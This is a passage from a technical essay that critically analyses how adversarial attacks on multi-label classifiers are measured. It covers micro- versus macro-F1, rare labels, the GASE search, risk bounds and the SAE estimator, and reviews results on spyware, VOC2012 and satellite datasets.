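If the attack instead reverses only negative predictions, 10% of them, the common label's F1 falls to 0.87 and the rare label's to 0.15. So nearly all of the gap between them in the mixed attack comes from added false positives. About 20 extra false positives, 2% of the inputs without the rare label, would halve its F1. False positives alone can't halve the common label's F1. Even if the classifier reported that label for all 500 inputs without it, its F1 would still be 0.62, provided recall stayed at 0.9.

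A large gap between micro-F1 and macro-F1 may therefore mostly reflect the kind of attack the researchers ran. This affects how to interpret the drops in these scores that researchers have measured on real classifiers, since an "untargeted" attack can add labels, remove them or do both.

The gap also depends on how strong the attack is. Here is the mixed attack again, with different shares of decisions reversed:

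| Decisions reversed | Common label F1 | Rare label F1 | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The difference between micro-F1 and macro-F1 peaks at about 0.27 and falls to zero when every decision is wrong. A study with a large attack budget could report that both averages fell equally and conclude that rare labels are no more fragile than common ones, while a study of the same classifier with a smaller budget would report the opposite. In this example, neither conclusion would follow from the scores.

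### Low scores have little left to lose

Real classifiers rarely start with equal F1 on common and rare labels. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) reports that one system for assigning diagnosis codes to hospital records has a micro-F1 of 0.54 and a macro-F1 of 0.07 without any attack. An attack that made every prediction wrong would lower micro-F1 by 0.54 and macro-F1 by 0.07. The larger drop in micro-F1 would make it look as if the attack had affected the common codes most.

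Relative drops fix that problem, but they can support the opposite conclusion from absolute drops. Suppose an attack on this system cut micro-F1 from 0.54 to 0.27 and macro-F1 from 0.07 to 0.01. Micro-F1 would lose more points (27 against 6), but macro-F1 would lose a larger share of its starting value (86% against 50%). If a paper reports only one kind of drop, that choice can determine which score appears to fall more. Readers can work out both drops if the paper gives the scores before and after the attack.

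Macro-F1 can also be low before an attack because a classifier always predicts the same common label. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), one method for labelling Reuters news stories always predicted "earn", the label for company earnings. It scored 0.42 on micro-F1 and 0.11 on macro-F1. A second method, which checked each label separately, raised macro-F1 to 0.38 with almost no change in micro-F1. The two methods would look about equally good on micro-F1 before an attack, but an attack could lower macro-F1 by at most 0.11 for the first method and 0.38 for the second.

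### Two formulas and one undefined score

Macro-F1 can also be computed as the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and this version falls less in the worked example. Both versions start at 0.90. After the 10% attack, precision is 0.82 for the common label and 0.08 for the rare one, and recall is 0.82 for both. The harmonic mean version falls to 0.58, while the plain average of the F1 scores falls to 0.48.

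Attacks can make the two formulas disagree much more. An attack could make a classifier miss nearly every true case of half the labels and predict the other half, all of them rare, for nearly every input. The missed labels can have precision near 1 and recall near 0, while the overpredicted labels have precision near 0 and recall near 1. Every label's F1 is then close to 0, yet the second formula gives about 0.5. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* recommends averaging the per-label F1 scores because the second formula rewards such lopsided errors. Papers often don't say which formula they used. Opitz looked at 42 overview papers for shared language-processing tasks. Macro-F1 was the most frequent metric, but only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for their metric.

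Undefined scores can also distort macro-F1. If a label occurs in the test data but the classifier never predicts it, its precision is 0 divided by 0. F1 computed from the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives is still 0, but code that computes F1 from precision and recall may return no value. If researchers then skip such labels, an attack that stops the classifier from ever predicting a label removes that label from the average, and macro-F1 could go up.

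F1 is undefined only when a label has no true cases in the test set and no predictions, which mostly happens to rare labels. The *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, sets the score to 0 by default and lets the user choose 1 or leave the label out of the average. In an example with 16 labels, 15 keep an F1 of 0.70 throughout an attack, while the last has no true cases and no predictions until the attack adds one false positive. Macro-F1 then doesn't change if the undefined score was set to 0, falls by 0.06 if it was set to 1, and falls by 0.04 if the label was left out.

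Baygin and colleagues give a small example in which the same predictions have a macro-F1 of 0.667 or 0.444, depending on whether the average includes an absent class. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023) found that earlier work had calculated macro-F1 sub-optimally and that correcting the calculation doubled the score. With an error that large, the effect of most attacks on rare labels could not be measured reliably.

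### Noise from a handful of positives

With 10 true cases in the test set, hiding one correctly detected case lowers the rare label's F1 from 0.90 to 0.84. Hiding one case of the common label changes its F1 by about 0.001. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion such as recall, and it works fairly well for small samples. For a recall of 0.90, the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98 with 10 positives and from 0.87 to 0.92 with 500.

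Averaging over labels doesn't reliably remove this noise, because macro-F1 gives a label with three test cases as much weight as one with three thousand. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show how much this can matter in a benchmark of recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Under the standard protocol, 13 labels have fewer than 10 test examples. On one of the benchmark's tasks, dropping the four labels with fewer than 10 positives changed which method came first. They averaged the area under the ROC curve, a ranking score, over labels in the same way that macro-F1 averages F1.

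Formulas for the uncertainty of macro-F1 exist, but they are least reliable when there are few cases, which is when they would be most useful. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, simulated a three-way classification problem in which one class made up 80% of cases. With 25 cases, their 95% interval for macro-F1 contained the true value only 79% of the time. With 500 cases, it did so about 94% of the time.

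One advantage of an attack evaluation is that it tests the same inputs before and after the attack. Berger and colleagues recommend paired comparisons, for instance by resampling the test set many times and computing the difference on each resample. For an attack, this would keep chance variation in the test set from being mistaken for an effect of the perturbation, but it can't compensate for having only three positives to attack.

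### Measures that separate fragility from rarity

Recall and the false-positive rate are the obvious replacements for F1. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that neither depends on prevalence, unlike precision, though a small test set can still give a poor estimate of them. Opitz shows that the plain average of recall over classes is likewise unaffected by prevalence, while macro-F1 is not. (Research on training with unbalanced classes uses a similar average under the name "balanced robustness".)

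Opitz also describes a correction that rescales the counts as if all classes were equally common. For a single yes-or-no label, this amounts to setting $\pi$ to 0.5 in the formula above. Here is how these measures describe the 10% attack:

| Measure | Common label, before and after | Rare label, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 → 0.82 | 0.90 → 0.14 |
| Recall | 0.90 → 0.82 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
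| False-positive rate | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.001 → 0.101 |
| F1 rescaled to equal prevalence | 0.90 → 0.82 | 0.95 → 0.85 |

The rescaled drops are 0.08 and 0.09, which is about what one would hope for from an attack that treated the labels alike.

The most direct measure is the flip rate, the share of initially correct decisions that the attack makes wrong. Researchers should compute it separately for labels that are present and labels that are absent. In the worked example, 989 of the rare label's 998 correct decisions are "no". An attack that hid all nine detected cases and did nothing else would have an overall flip rate of only 0.9%, making the label look almost immune. Hiding every detected case of the common label would give an overall flip rate of 50%. The hiding rate, which is the share of detected cases that the attack hides, would be 100% for both labels.

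Flip rates are also biased, because they count only decisions the classifier got right before the attack. If a classifier recognizes 3 of 10 power poles, those three are probably the clearest and may be harder than average to hide. It makes sense to report recall before the attack alongside the flip rate.

Some studies compute F1 only on rare labels. Xiao and colleagues, for example, report a macro-F1 over the fifth of labels that are rarest in training. This can show that rare labels' scores drop, but it can't explain why, because every label in that group has the prevalence problem. It would be more useful to calculate what each label's F1 should be if the attack had the same hiding and showing rates on all labels, and then check whether the rare ones fall below that. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* describes how to calculate the expected spread of an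 F1 score by treating true positives and false positives as independent random counts. If a rare label's F1 lies inside that spread, the score is not evidence that the label is especially fragile.

Average precision ranks all inputs by their score for a label and averages the precision as recall rises. It doesn't use a decision threshold, so it helps if designers set thresholds badly for rare labels. However, an attack that pushes true cases from just above the threshold to just below it can flip all of those decisions while barely changing the ranking.

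Average precision also depends on prevalence. When Baygin and colleagues lowered prevalence from 50% to 1% and kept the score distributions fixed, average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354, while the area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.866. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) describes normalized precision, an earlier proposal for comparing labels that uses the same standard ratio of positives to negatives for every label.

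## Mathematical analysis: how one perturbation changes several labels

The number of labels that one perturbation can flip depends on how far each label's score is from its threshold and on whether the changes that flip each label point in similar directions. An example with three labels, A, B and C, shows both effects.

### Three labels and one budget

Suppose each score is a weighted sum of the input numbers, $h_j(x) = w_j \cdot x$, with a threshold of 0. Each weight vector $w_j$ has length 1, and all three labels are present, each with a score of 0.3. A perturbation $r$ changes the score of label $j$ by $w_j \cdot r$, so if the only goal is to hide A, the smallest perturbation moves the input by 0.3 directly against $w_A$.

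The cosine of the angle between two weight vectors measures how closely they are aligned. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Let A and B have a cosine of 0.9, and let C be at right angles to both. The smallest perturbation that brings two labels with cosine $c$ down to the threshold pushes against both vectors equally, and its L2 size is

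$$0.3\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}.$$

This gives a minimum perturbation size of about 0.31 for hiding A and B, but 0.42 for A and C. Hiding all three takes 0.43. With a budget of 0.35, the attacker can hide A and B together. If all three vectors were at right angles to each other, the attacker could hide only one label with the same budget.

Alignment can also make an attack harder. Suppose A is present with a score of 0.3 and B is absent with a score of −0.3. To flip both, the attacker must lower one score and raise the other, although most perturbations move the two scores the same way. The relevant cosine is now −0.9, and the required perturbation size rises to 1.34. Alignment therefore reduces the perturbation needed to hide both labels or show both, but increases the perturbation needed to swap one for the other.

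An attacker who wants to hide A and keep B also has less room for error, because hiding A alone lowers B's score to 0.03.

### Finding the worst set of labels

For an input $x$ and a set of labels $T$, Yang and colleagues look for the smallest perturbation that makes every decision in $T$ wrong and leaves the others right. $C(x)$ is the size of the largest $T$ whose perturbation fits within the budget, and attackability is the average of $C(x)$ over inputs. In the example, a budget of 0.35 gives $C(x) = 2$.

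For a linear classifier, flipping a label requires $r$ to satisfy a linear constraint. Finding the largest number of linear constraints that can hold together is the maximum feasible subsystem problem, which *Faster Maximum Feasible Subsystem Solutions for Dense Constraint Matrices* (2021) notes is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Yang and colleagues also describe their problem as NP-hard. It combines a binary choice for each label with a continuous choice of perturbation.

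Small cases can still be easy. With the 16 spyware labels and a linear classifier, a computer could check all 65,536 label sets by solving a small optimisation problem for each. The 80 labels of MS-COCO have about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ sets, which is too many to check this way. A neural network is harder still because its decision boundaries are curved, and an attack can fail to find the smallest perturbation even for a single set.

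### The greedy algorithm GASE

A greedy search avoids checking every set by adding one label at a time. In its plain form, it runs a trial attack for every remaining label at each step, then picks one of the labels that add least to the size of the perturbation. By Yang and colleagues' formula, this takes 124 attacks to reach 10 labels out of 16. Their faster algorithm, Greedy Attack Space Expansion or GASE, replaces the trial attacks with an estimate and needs only 9. It works as follows:

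1. Start with an empty set $S$ and no perturbation, $r = 0$.
2. For every label outside $S$, divide its current margin by the length of its score's gradient:

$$d_j = \frac{|h_j(x+r)|}{\|\nabla h_j(x+r)\|_2}.$$

3. Pick one label at random from those with the smallest ratios and add it to $S$.
4. Run a targeted attack, such as PGD, to find a small perturbation that flips every label in $S$. This becomes the new $r$.
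5. Return to step 2, unless $r$ has reached the budget or $S$ contains every label.

For a linear classifier, $d_j$ is exactly the distance from the current input to label $j$'s boundary. An attack on one label also shrinks the margins of labels aligned with it, so the algorithm benefits from alignment even though it never compares the directions of two boundaries.

In the three-label example, every ratio starts at 0.3, so the first choice is random. If GASE picks A, the attack leaves B with a ratio of 0.03 and C with 0.3. GASE then adds B, which takes a total perturbation of 0.31. Adding C would take 0.43, which is over the budget of 0.35, so the count is 2. But if GASE picks C first, A and B both stay at 0.3, and adding either one takes 0.42. The search ends with a count of 1, although a perturbation that flips two labels exists.

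Any set that GASE flips within the budget is a real attack, so its count is a lower bound on $C(x)$. (The printed algorithm adds a label before it checks the cost, so the last label should not count if its attack went over budget.)

Yang and colleagues tested GASE on the spyware apps, a set of proteins, the satellite images and VOC2012, a collection of photographs with 20 object labels. GASE flipped significantly more labels than random selection did, especially with small budgets. It also beat "oblivious" search, which ranks the labels once by how large a perturbation is needed to flip each alone. The plain greedy search did about as well as GASE or slightly worse, despite running many more attacks. The maximum number of labels that could be flipped is unknown for these classifiers, so the comparison can't establish how close GASE comes to it.

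### The one-quarter guarantee

Yang and colleagues also state a guarantee for randomised greedy search. They give each set of labels the value

$$\psi(S) = |S| - g(S),$$

where $g(S)$ is the squared L2 size of the smallest perturbation that flips the labels. If $\hat S$ is the set that the search finds and $S^*$ is the best set, then

$$\psi(\hat S) \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\,\psi(S^*).$$

Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues prove the factor of one quarter in *Submodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints* under three conditions. The value must never be negative. It must be submodular, meaning that an item adds no more value to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The permitted sets must also form a matroid, which requires, among other things, that every subset of a permitted set is permitted.

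Aligned labels violate the submodularity condition. In the example, hiding B alone gains the attacker $1 - 0.09 = 0.91$. Once the attacker has hidden A, hiding B gains 0.995, because it takes little extra perturbation. The proof cites *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016), but the theorem in that paper establishes only a weaker property, which allows increasing returns up to a limit. The theorem also concerns a different choice, that of which variables a statistical model may use.

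The other two conditions can also fail. Yang and colleagues require sets of at least $k$ labels, and removing one label from a set of exactly $k$ breaks that rule, so the permitted sets are not a matroid. $\psi$ can also be negative. One of their later experiments on VOC2012 uses an L2 budget of 10. A perturbation that needed the whole budget would have a squared size of 100, so $\psi$ would be −80 even if all 20 labels flipped.

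A weaker guarantee may still hold if the constraint is a maximum number of labels. *Weakly Submodular Maximization Beyond Cardinality Constraints* (2017) proves a factor of $(1+1/\gamma)^{-2}$ for matroid constraints, where $\gamma$ measures how close the function is to submodular. When $\gamma = 1$, the factor is again one quarter. For the three labels above, $\gamma$ is about 0.96 and the factor is 0.24. With scores of 0.9 instead of 0.3, $\gamma$ drops to 0.33 and the factor to 0.06.

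Even a valid guarantee for $\psi$ would not ensure at least a quarter of the maximum number of label flips. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 quadruples $g(S)$ and leaves $|S|$ unchanged, so the value $\psi$ assigns to a set depends on the pixel units. The support for GASE comes from its experimental results.

### The first risk bound: clean error, attack size and weights

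GASE measures attackability on particular inputs. To learn what drives it in general, Yang and colleagues derived upper bounds on the expected loss under attack for new data. Their loss is the Euclidean distance between the scores and the correct labels, coded as +1 and −1. For a linear classifier with weight matrix $W$, the first step is

$$\text{training loss under attack} \;\le\; \text{clean training loss} + \max(\|W\|, 1)\,\varepsilon.$$

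Here $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a change to the input. It is 1 for three unit weight vectors at right angles to each other, 1.38 for A, B and C in the example, and 1.73 for three identical unit vectors.

The second step adds an allowance for the difference between training data and new data. The allowance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. It grows with the number of labels, the size of the inputs, and the spectral norm and rank of $W$. The rank is the number of independent directions among the weight vectors. The bound for neural networks has the same parts but uses the product of all the layers' spectral norms. In this bound, ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 each multiply the attack size by 1,024, if the activation functions between them have a maximum slope of 1.

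These are upper limits, and they can be very loose. Take the 483 spyware apps in the training set, and suppose that the inputs and the spectral norm have size 1. One term of the allowance is then

$$\frac{12\sqrt{\pi}\,(16+2)}{\sqrt{483}} \approx 17,$$

although the loss on an unperturbed input of that size can't exceed 5. It would take about 5,900 apps to bring this single term down to 5. The bound is therefore useless as a prediction of the loss, and a change that lowers it need not lower the actual loss. What it offers is a list of factors that might matter.

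Low rank reduces the allowance for new data, but it doesn't by itself keep the labels' boundaries apart. Yang and colleagues recommend it for robustness, yet a classifier whose weight vectors are all identical has a rank of 1, the lowest possible, and its labels all flip together.

### Aligned boundaries and the second risk bound

The same three researchers took up alignment directly in *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification*. They use the hinge loss, which is 0 for a label whose score is on the correct side by at least 1 and rises steadily as the score moves the other way. Every wrong decision adds at least 1 to this loss, so a limit on the loss is also a limit on the number of wrong decisions. Under attack, the training loss exceeds the clean loss by at most $\varepsilon$ times the average of

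$$C_{W,z} = \max_{b_1,\dots,b_m \in \{0,1\}} \Big\| \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j\, y_j\, w_j \Big\|_2.$$

The numbers $b_j$ select a set of labels, and $y_j$ reverses the weight vector $w_j$ of any label that is absent. $C_{W,z}$ is the greatest length that the sum of the selected signed vectors $y_j w_j$ can have. For A, B and C it is 2.19, compared with 1.73 for three vectors at right angles and 3 for three identical ones. For vectors of fixed length, it is largest when all the signed vectors point in the same direction. This formalizes the claim that aligned boundaries let a perturbation carry over from one label to another.

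The allowance for new data contains another quantity, the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the trained classifier reveals about the examples it learned from. The researchers argue that aligned boundaries reduce it, and conclude that alignment improves accuracy on clean data while making attacks more damaging. However, they show only that alignment lowers an upper limit on the conditional mutual information, so the quantity itself could stay the same.

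They also tested the trade-off on the spyware apps by training with a penalty that discourages attacks from spreading across labels. As the penalty increased, the average absolute cosine between the labels' weight vectors fell from 0.23 to 0.12, while F1 rose under attack and fell on clean data. Those averages include each label's cosine of 1 with itself; without these, the average fell from about 0.18 to 0.06.

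These cosines are far below the 0.9 in the example. At a cosine of 0.18, hiding two labels with scores of 0.3 takes a perturbation of 0.39, only 8% less than at a cosine of 0. Particular pairs may be much more closely aligned, but the average alignment makes this classifier only slightly easier to attack. The penalty also acts on margins, so the gain in robustness may not have come mainly from the change in alignment.

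Having many outputs can also make a network less vulnerable. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that perform several tasks on one image, such as estimating depth and identifying the object at each pixel. For very small perturbations, it measures vulnerability by the gradient of the average loss. If the gradients of $M$ tasks are unrelated, they partly cancel, and vulnerability falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. Correlation between the gradients weakens this effect. With 16 tasks, vulnerability is 0.25 of the single-task value if the gradients are unrelated, but 0.95 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9.

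The two results agree when the average loss is converted to a total. For 16 unrelated tasks, the average is a quarter of the single-task value, so the total is four times that value. $C_{W,z}$ is also 4 for 16 orthogonal unit vectors. Adding labels increases the total damage an attacker can do but reduces the average damage per label. Alignment increases both the total and the average.

### The soft attackability estimator

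Unlike GASE, the soft attackability estimator (SAE) needs neither a budget nor a series of attacks. It approximates each score as a linear function around the original input and finds the direction in which a small step would bring the labels closest to flipping.

For a direction $u$ of length 1 and a label whose score falls along it, the estimated distance to the boundary is $h_j(x)/(-u\cdot\nabla h_j(x))$. SAE adds up the reciprocals of these distances, so nearby boundaries count most, and leaves out labels that the step would make safer. Its value for an input is the largest sum over all directions:

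$$\phi(x) = \max_{\|u\|_2=1} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max\left(\frac{-u\cdot\nabla h_j(x)}{h_j(x)},\; 0\right).$$

This equals the length of the longest vector that can be made by summing $-\nabla h_j(x)/h_j(x)$ over a set of labels. A greedy procedure searches for that set by adding one vector at a time and stopping when no addition makes the sum longer. In the example, SAE is 7.3 for A, B and C and would be 5.8 if all three vectors were at right angles to each other.

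SAE can be far larger than the number of labels, because one label very close to its threshold contributes a large reciprocal. With a gradient of length 1, a score of 0.001 contributes up to 1,000, even though it represents only one possible flip.

*Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* compares SAE with GASE on three datasets. On each dataset, the researchers trained five versions of a classifier, each with a larger penalty on the nuclear norm of the weights than the last. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along its main directions. Penalizing it discourages both large weights and high rank.

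| Dataset and GASE budget | Nuclear-norm penalty | Labels flipped by GASE | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware apps, 16 labels, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 13.5 | 31.5 |
| | 0.00001 | 11.4 | 19.2 |
| | 0.0001 | 10.8 | 18.1 |
| | 0.001 | 6.9 | 14.6 |
| | 0.01 | 4.3 | 11.2 |
| VOC2012, 20 labels, ε = 10 | 0 | 10.8 | 157.6 |
| | 0.0001 | 10.1 | 127.3 |
| | 0.001 | 9.3 | 77.6 |
| | 0.01 | 8.5 | 69.1 |
| | 0.1 | 4.9 | 61.0 |
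| Planet, 17 labels, ε = 2 | 0 | 13.1 | 267.1 |
| | 0.0001 | 12.2 | 221.5 |
| | 0.001 | 11.6 | 186.3 |
| | 0.01 | 10.5 | 158.2 |
| | 0.1 | 7.1 | 102.0 |

SAE and GASE rank the five versions identically on every dataset, which gives a Spearman rank correlation of 1. The paper reports a p-value of 0, but with five points the smallest possible two-sided value is 1/60. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because each series varies a single setting that lowers both measures. Comparing unrelated network designs would have been a harder test.

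SAE and the number of flipped labels don't change by similar amounts. On VOC2012, the last increase in the penalty cuts the number of flipped labels by 42% but lowers SAE by only 12%. SAE may be able to rank classifiers, but it can't predict how many labels an attacker will flip.

Reduced alignment between the weight vectors probably doesn't explain the fall in attackability either. For weight vectors of fixed length, the nuclear norm is lower when they are aligned. It is 1.73 for three identical unit vectors, compared with 3 for three at right angles. On its own, the nuclear-norm penalty would therefore encourage alignment.

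A simpler explanation is that some of the classifiers had partly stopped responding to their inputs. In Yang and colleagues' earlier tests without an attack, the strongest penalties in the table lowered macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.34 on the spyware apps, from 0.74 to 0.14 on VOC2012 and from 0.36 to 0.19 on Planet. Micro-F1 fell much less, to between 0.60 and 0.70, so the classifiers probably got worse mainly on rare labels. A classifier that never reports a label can't lose a correct detection of it, and the label may also be hard to add with a showing attack. Low attackability can therefore come with worse detection of rare labels.

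GASE and SAE both use a linear approximation that is accurate only near the current input. Suppose a label's score before the final sigmoid layer changes by 1 for each unit of perturbation, and its confidence after the sigmoid is 0.95, with a threshold of 0.5. The true distance to the boundary is 2.9, but dividing the margin by the gradient at the sigmoid's output gives an estimate of 9.5. At a confidence of 0.55, the true distance and the estimate are both about 0.2. GASE can correct some of this error because it recomputes the ratios after each attack, whereas SAE uses only the gradients at the original input.

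### Where label frequency could enter

Neither risk bound contains a term for how often a label occurs in the training data. Attackability also weights all labels equally, since flipping "car" and flipping "power pole" both add 1 to the count. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect rare labels to flip first unless we also assume that rarity is related to margins, gradients or alignment.

Label frequency affects alignment indirectly, through the signs $y_j$. Suppose a rare label occurs in 1% of inputs and always appears with a common label that occurs in 50%. Both are present in 1% of inputs and both absent in 50%, so they disagree in the other 49%. If their weight vectors have a cosine of 0.9, the average signed cosine is only $0.9 \times (0.51 - 0.49) = 0.018$. An attack on the common label will carry over easily to the rare label when both are present, but on most inputs with the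 common label it will push the rare label's score further from its threshold. Two labels with the same cosine of 0.9 that each occur in 1% of inputs have an average signed cosine of at least 0.86, mostly because both are usually absent. An attack that adds one of them to the classifier's prediction will tend to add the other.

The most direct assumption that would make rare labels more vulnerable is that they have smaller margins. If C's score in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.3, GASE would pick it first, and a perturbation of 0.32 would hide all three labels. But the assumption needs separate tests for present and absent labels. A classifier that has seen few power poles may give real ones scores barely above the threshold, which would make them easy to hide. The same classifier may give photographs without power poles very low scores, which would make false ones hard to add. Van Thiel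 found that absent labels get lower confidence when they are rare, which suggests that showing attacks would have more difficulty adding them.

Noisier boundaries could have a similar effect even if margins are no smaller. Training on few examples may give weight to irrelevant input features. Suppose this adds a random component to a rare label's weight vector, equal in length to the useful part and perpendicular to both that part and the input. The score stays at 0.3, but the gradient's length rises from 1 to 1.41, so the distance to the boundary falls to 0.21.

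Third, rare labels may become more closely aligned with one another. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model of single-choice classification, the weight vectors of rare classes become identical once the class imbalance passes a certain level. This effect depends on how training penalises large weights, and *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) finds that it does not occur when the penalty is small. The result may not carry over to multi-label classifiers, which make a separate decision for each label.

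GASE could help test these assumptions. Its ratios at the start of the search estimate each label's distance to its boundary, and researchers could plot these estimates against training frequency, separately for present and absent labels. Yang and colleagues report only the average number of flipped labels, so readers can't tell whether rare labels were among them.

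## Experiments that measure F1 under attack on image and malware classifiers

Comparing micro-F1 and macro-F1 before and after an attack gives some indirect evidence of which labels the attack affected, because macro-F1 weights rare labels much more heavily. Yang, Han and Zhang measured both scores on three datasets, with two attack budgets each, in *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification*. Macro-F1 lost more points than micro-F1 in only one of the six comparisons.

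### Datasets, classifiers and budgets

The researchers split each dataset at random into 50% for training, 30% for validation and 20% for testing. The last two columns below are approximate figures calculated from these percentages.

| Dataset | Inputs | Labels | Labels per input | Test inputs | Average true cases per label in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware (spyware apps) | 966 | 16 | 2.07 | 193 | 25 |
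| VOC2012 (photographs) | 17,125 | 20 | 1.39 | 3,425 | 238 |
| Planet (satellite images) | 40,479 | 17 | 2.87 | 8,096 | 1,367 |

The Creepware classifier is a linear support vector machine, which scores each label with a weighted sum of the input features. The features are service-access records and word statistics that give extra weight to words few descriptions use. For VOC2012 and Planet, Yang and colleagues replaced the last layer of Inception-V3, an image network from 2015, with a separate yes-or-no output for each label.

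The goal of the attack is to flip as many labels as possible within an L2 budget. The researchers used the greedy GASE search to count flips, and presumably used the same search to generate the altered inputs for measuring F1.

The image budgets, 0.1 and 1, are very small. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and Inception-V3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. A perturbation with an L2 size of 0.1 can change at most 650 of the 268,203 values in such an image by half a grey level or more. A budget of 1 raises that limit to about 65,000. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round away any change smaller than half a grey level, so an attacker who has to submit a picture file could probably not use the smaller attack.

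The Creepware budgets, 0.05 and 0.2, are harder to interpret because the researchers set no limits on the feature values. A spyware maker can easily rewrite a store description, so changes to the word features are realistic in principle. But without limits, the attack can give a word a negative frequency, which no description could produce. The researchers also ran the attack only in feature space, without building altered apps to match.

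### Scores before and after the attack

These results are for the classifiers without any defence. The gap is micro-F1 minus macro-F1, and each percentage is the loss as a share of the clean score.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Gap | Micro-F1 lost | Macro-F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | none | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.10 | | |
| | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.42 (55%) | 0.33 (50%) |
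| | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.66 (87%) | 0.54 (82%) |
| VOC2012 | none | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.09 | | |
| | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.34 (41%) | 0.45 (61%) |
| | 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.63 (76%) | 0.62 (84%) |
| Planet | none | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 | | |
| | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.41 (50%) | 0.23 (64%) |
| | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.76 (93%) | 0.33 (92%) |

The gap widens only on VOC2012 at the smaller budget, where it more than doubles. At the larger budget, it returns to about its original size. On Creepware, it almost disappears and then reverses.

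Relative losses give more support to the claim that rare labels suffer most. Macro-F1 loses a larger share of its clean score than micro-F1 does on VOC2012 at both budgets and on Planet at the smaller budget. On Creepware, micro-F1 loses a slightly larger share at both budgets. For Planet at ε = 1, the two relative losses are too close to rank, because the macro-F1 under attack is rounded to 0.03 and the loss could be anywhere from 90% to 93%.

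Even the relative loss on Planet at ε = 0.1 is weak evidence about rare labels. The F1 scores of the 17 labels add up to about 6.1 before the attack and 2.2 after it. Labels that started near zero can't have contributed much to that loss of 3.9, so most of it must have come from labels the classifier had handled reasonably well, which are probably the more common ones.

The reversal on Creepware might seem to show that common labels suffered most. Micro-F1 is a weighted average of the labels' F1 scores,

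$$F1_{\text{micro}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,F1_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{P_j + \hat P_j}{\sum_k (P_k + \hat P_k)},$$

where $P_j$ is the number of inputs that have label $j$ and $\hat P_j$ is the number for which the classifier reports it. Micro-F1 drops below macro-F1 when the labels with large weights have low scores. These may be common labels that the attack has hidden. But a rare label also gains weight if the attack adds it to many inputs. A label with 10 true cases that the classifier reports 200 times has the same weight as one with 105 true cases and 105 reports. Without the F1 score of each label, which the researchers don't give, there is no way to tell these explanations apart.

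### Hidden labels and added labels

Very different attacks can cause the same drop in micro-F1. Suppose that precision and recall on VOC2012 were both 0.83 before an attack. Micro-F1 would fall to 0.49 if the attack hid 54% of the correctly detected labels, or if it instead added about two false labels to each photograph.

If all labels were equally easy to flip, only the attack that adds labels would widen the gap between the F1 averages, because false positives lower F1 most for rare labels. An attack that mainly adds labels could therefore explain the wider gap on VOC2012, but so could rare labels being easier to flip.

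For the larger budgets on Planet and Creepware, the scores do show that the attack hid many labels. On Planet, a micro-F1 of 0.82 requires a pooled recall of at least 69%. After the attack, micro-F1 is 0.06. Even if the classifier reported every absent label on every image, which is the most that false positives could contribute, recall could be no higher than 18%. The attack must therefore have hidden roughly three-quarters or more of the labels that the classifier had detected. The same calculation for Creepware at ε = 0.2 gives a minimum of about a third. (Both figures assume that the test inputs have as many labels on average as the whole dataset.)

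On VOC2012, the calculation gives no useful minimum at either budget, so the mix of hidden and added labels is unknown for the only result in which the absolute gap widens.

### Training classifiers to limit the attack's spread

The researchers also tried to make the classifiers more robust. Their main defence, ARM-SAE, penalises a classifier during training if a small step in one direction would push many labels towards the wrong answer. It adds a modified version of the soft attackability estimator, SAE, to the training loss:

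$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\hat\phi(x_i)\right], \qquad \hat\phi(x) = \max_{S}\Big\|\sum_{j\in S} c_j\,y_j\nabla h_j(x)\Big\|_2, \qquad c_j = \min\left(e^{-y_j h_j(x)},\,\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right).$$

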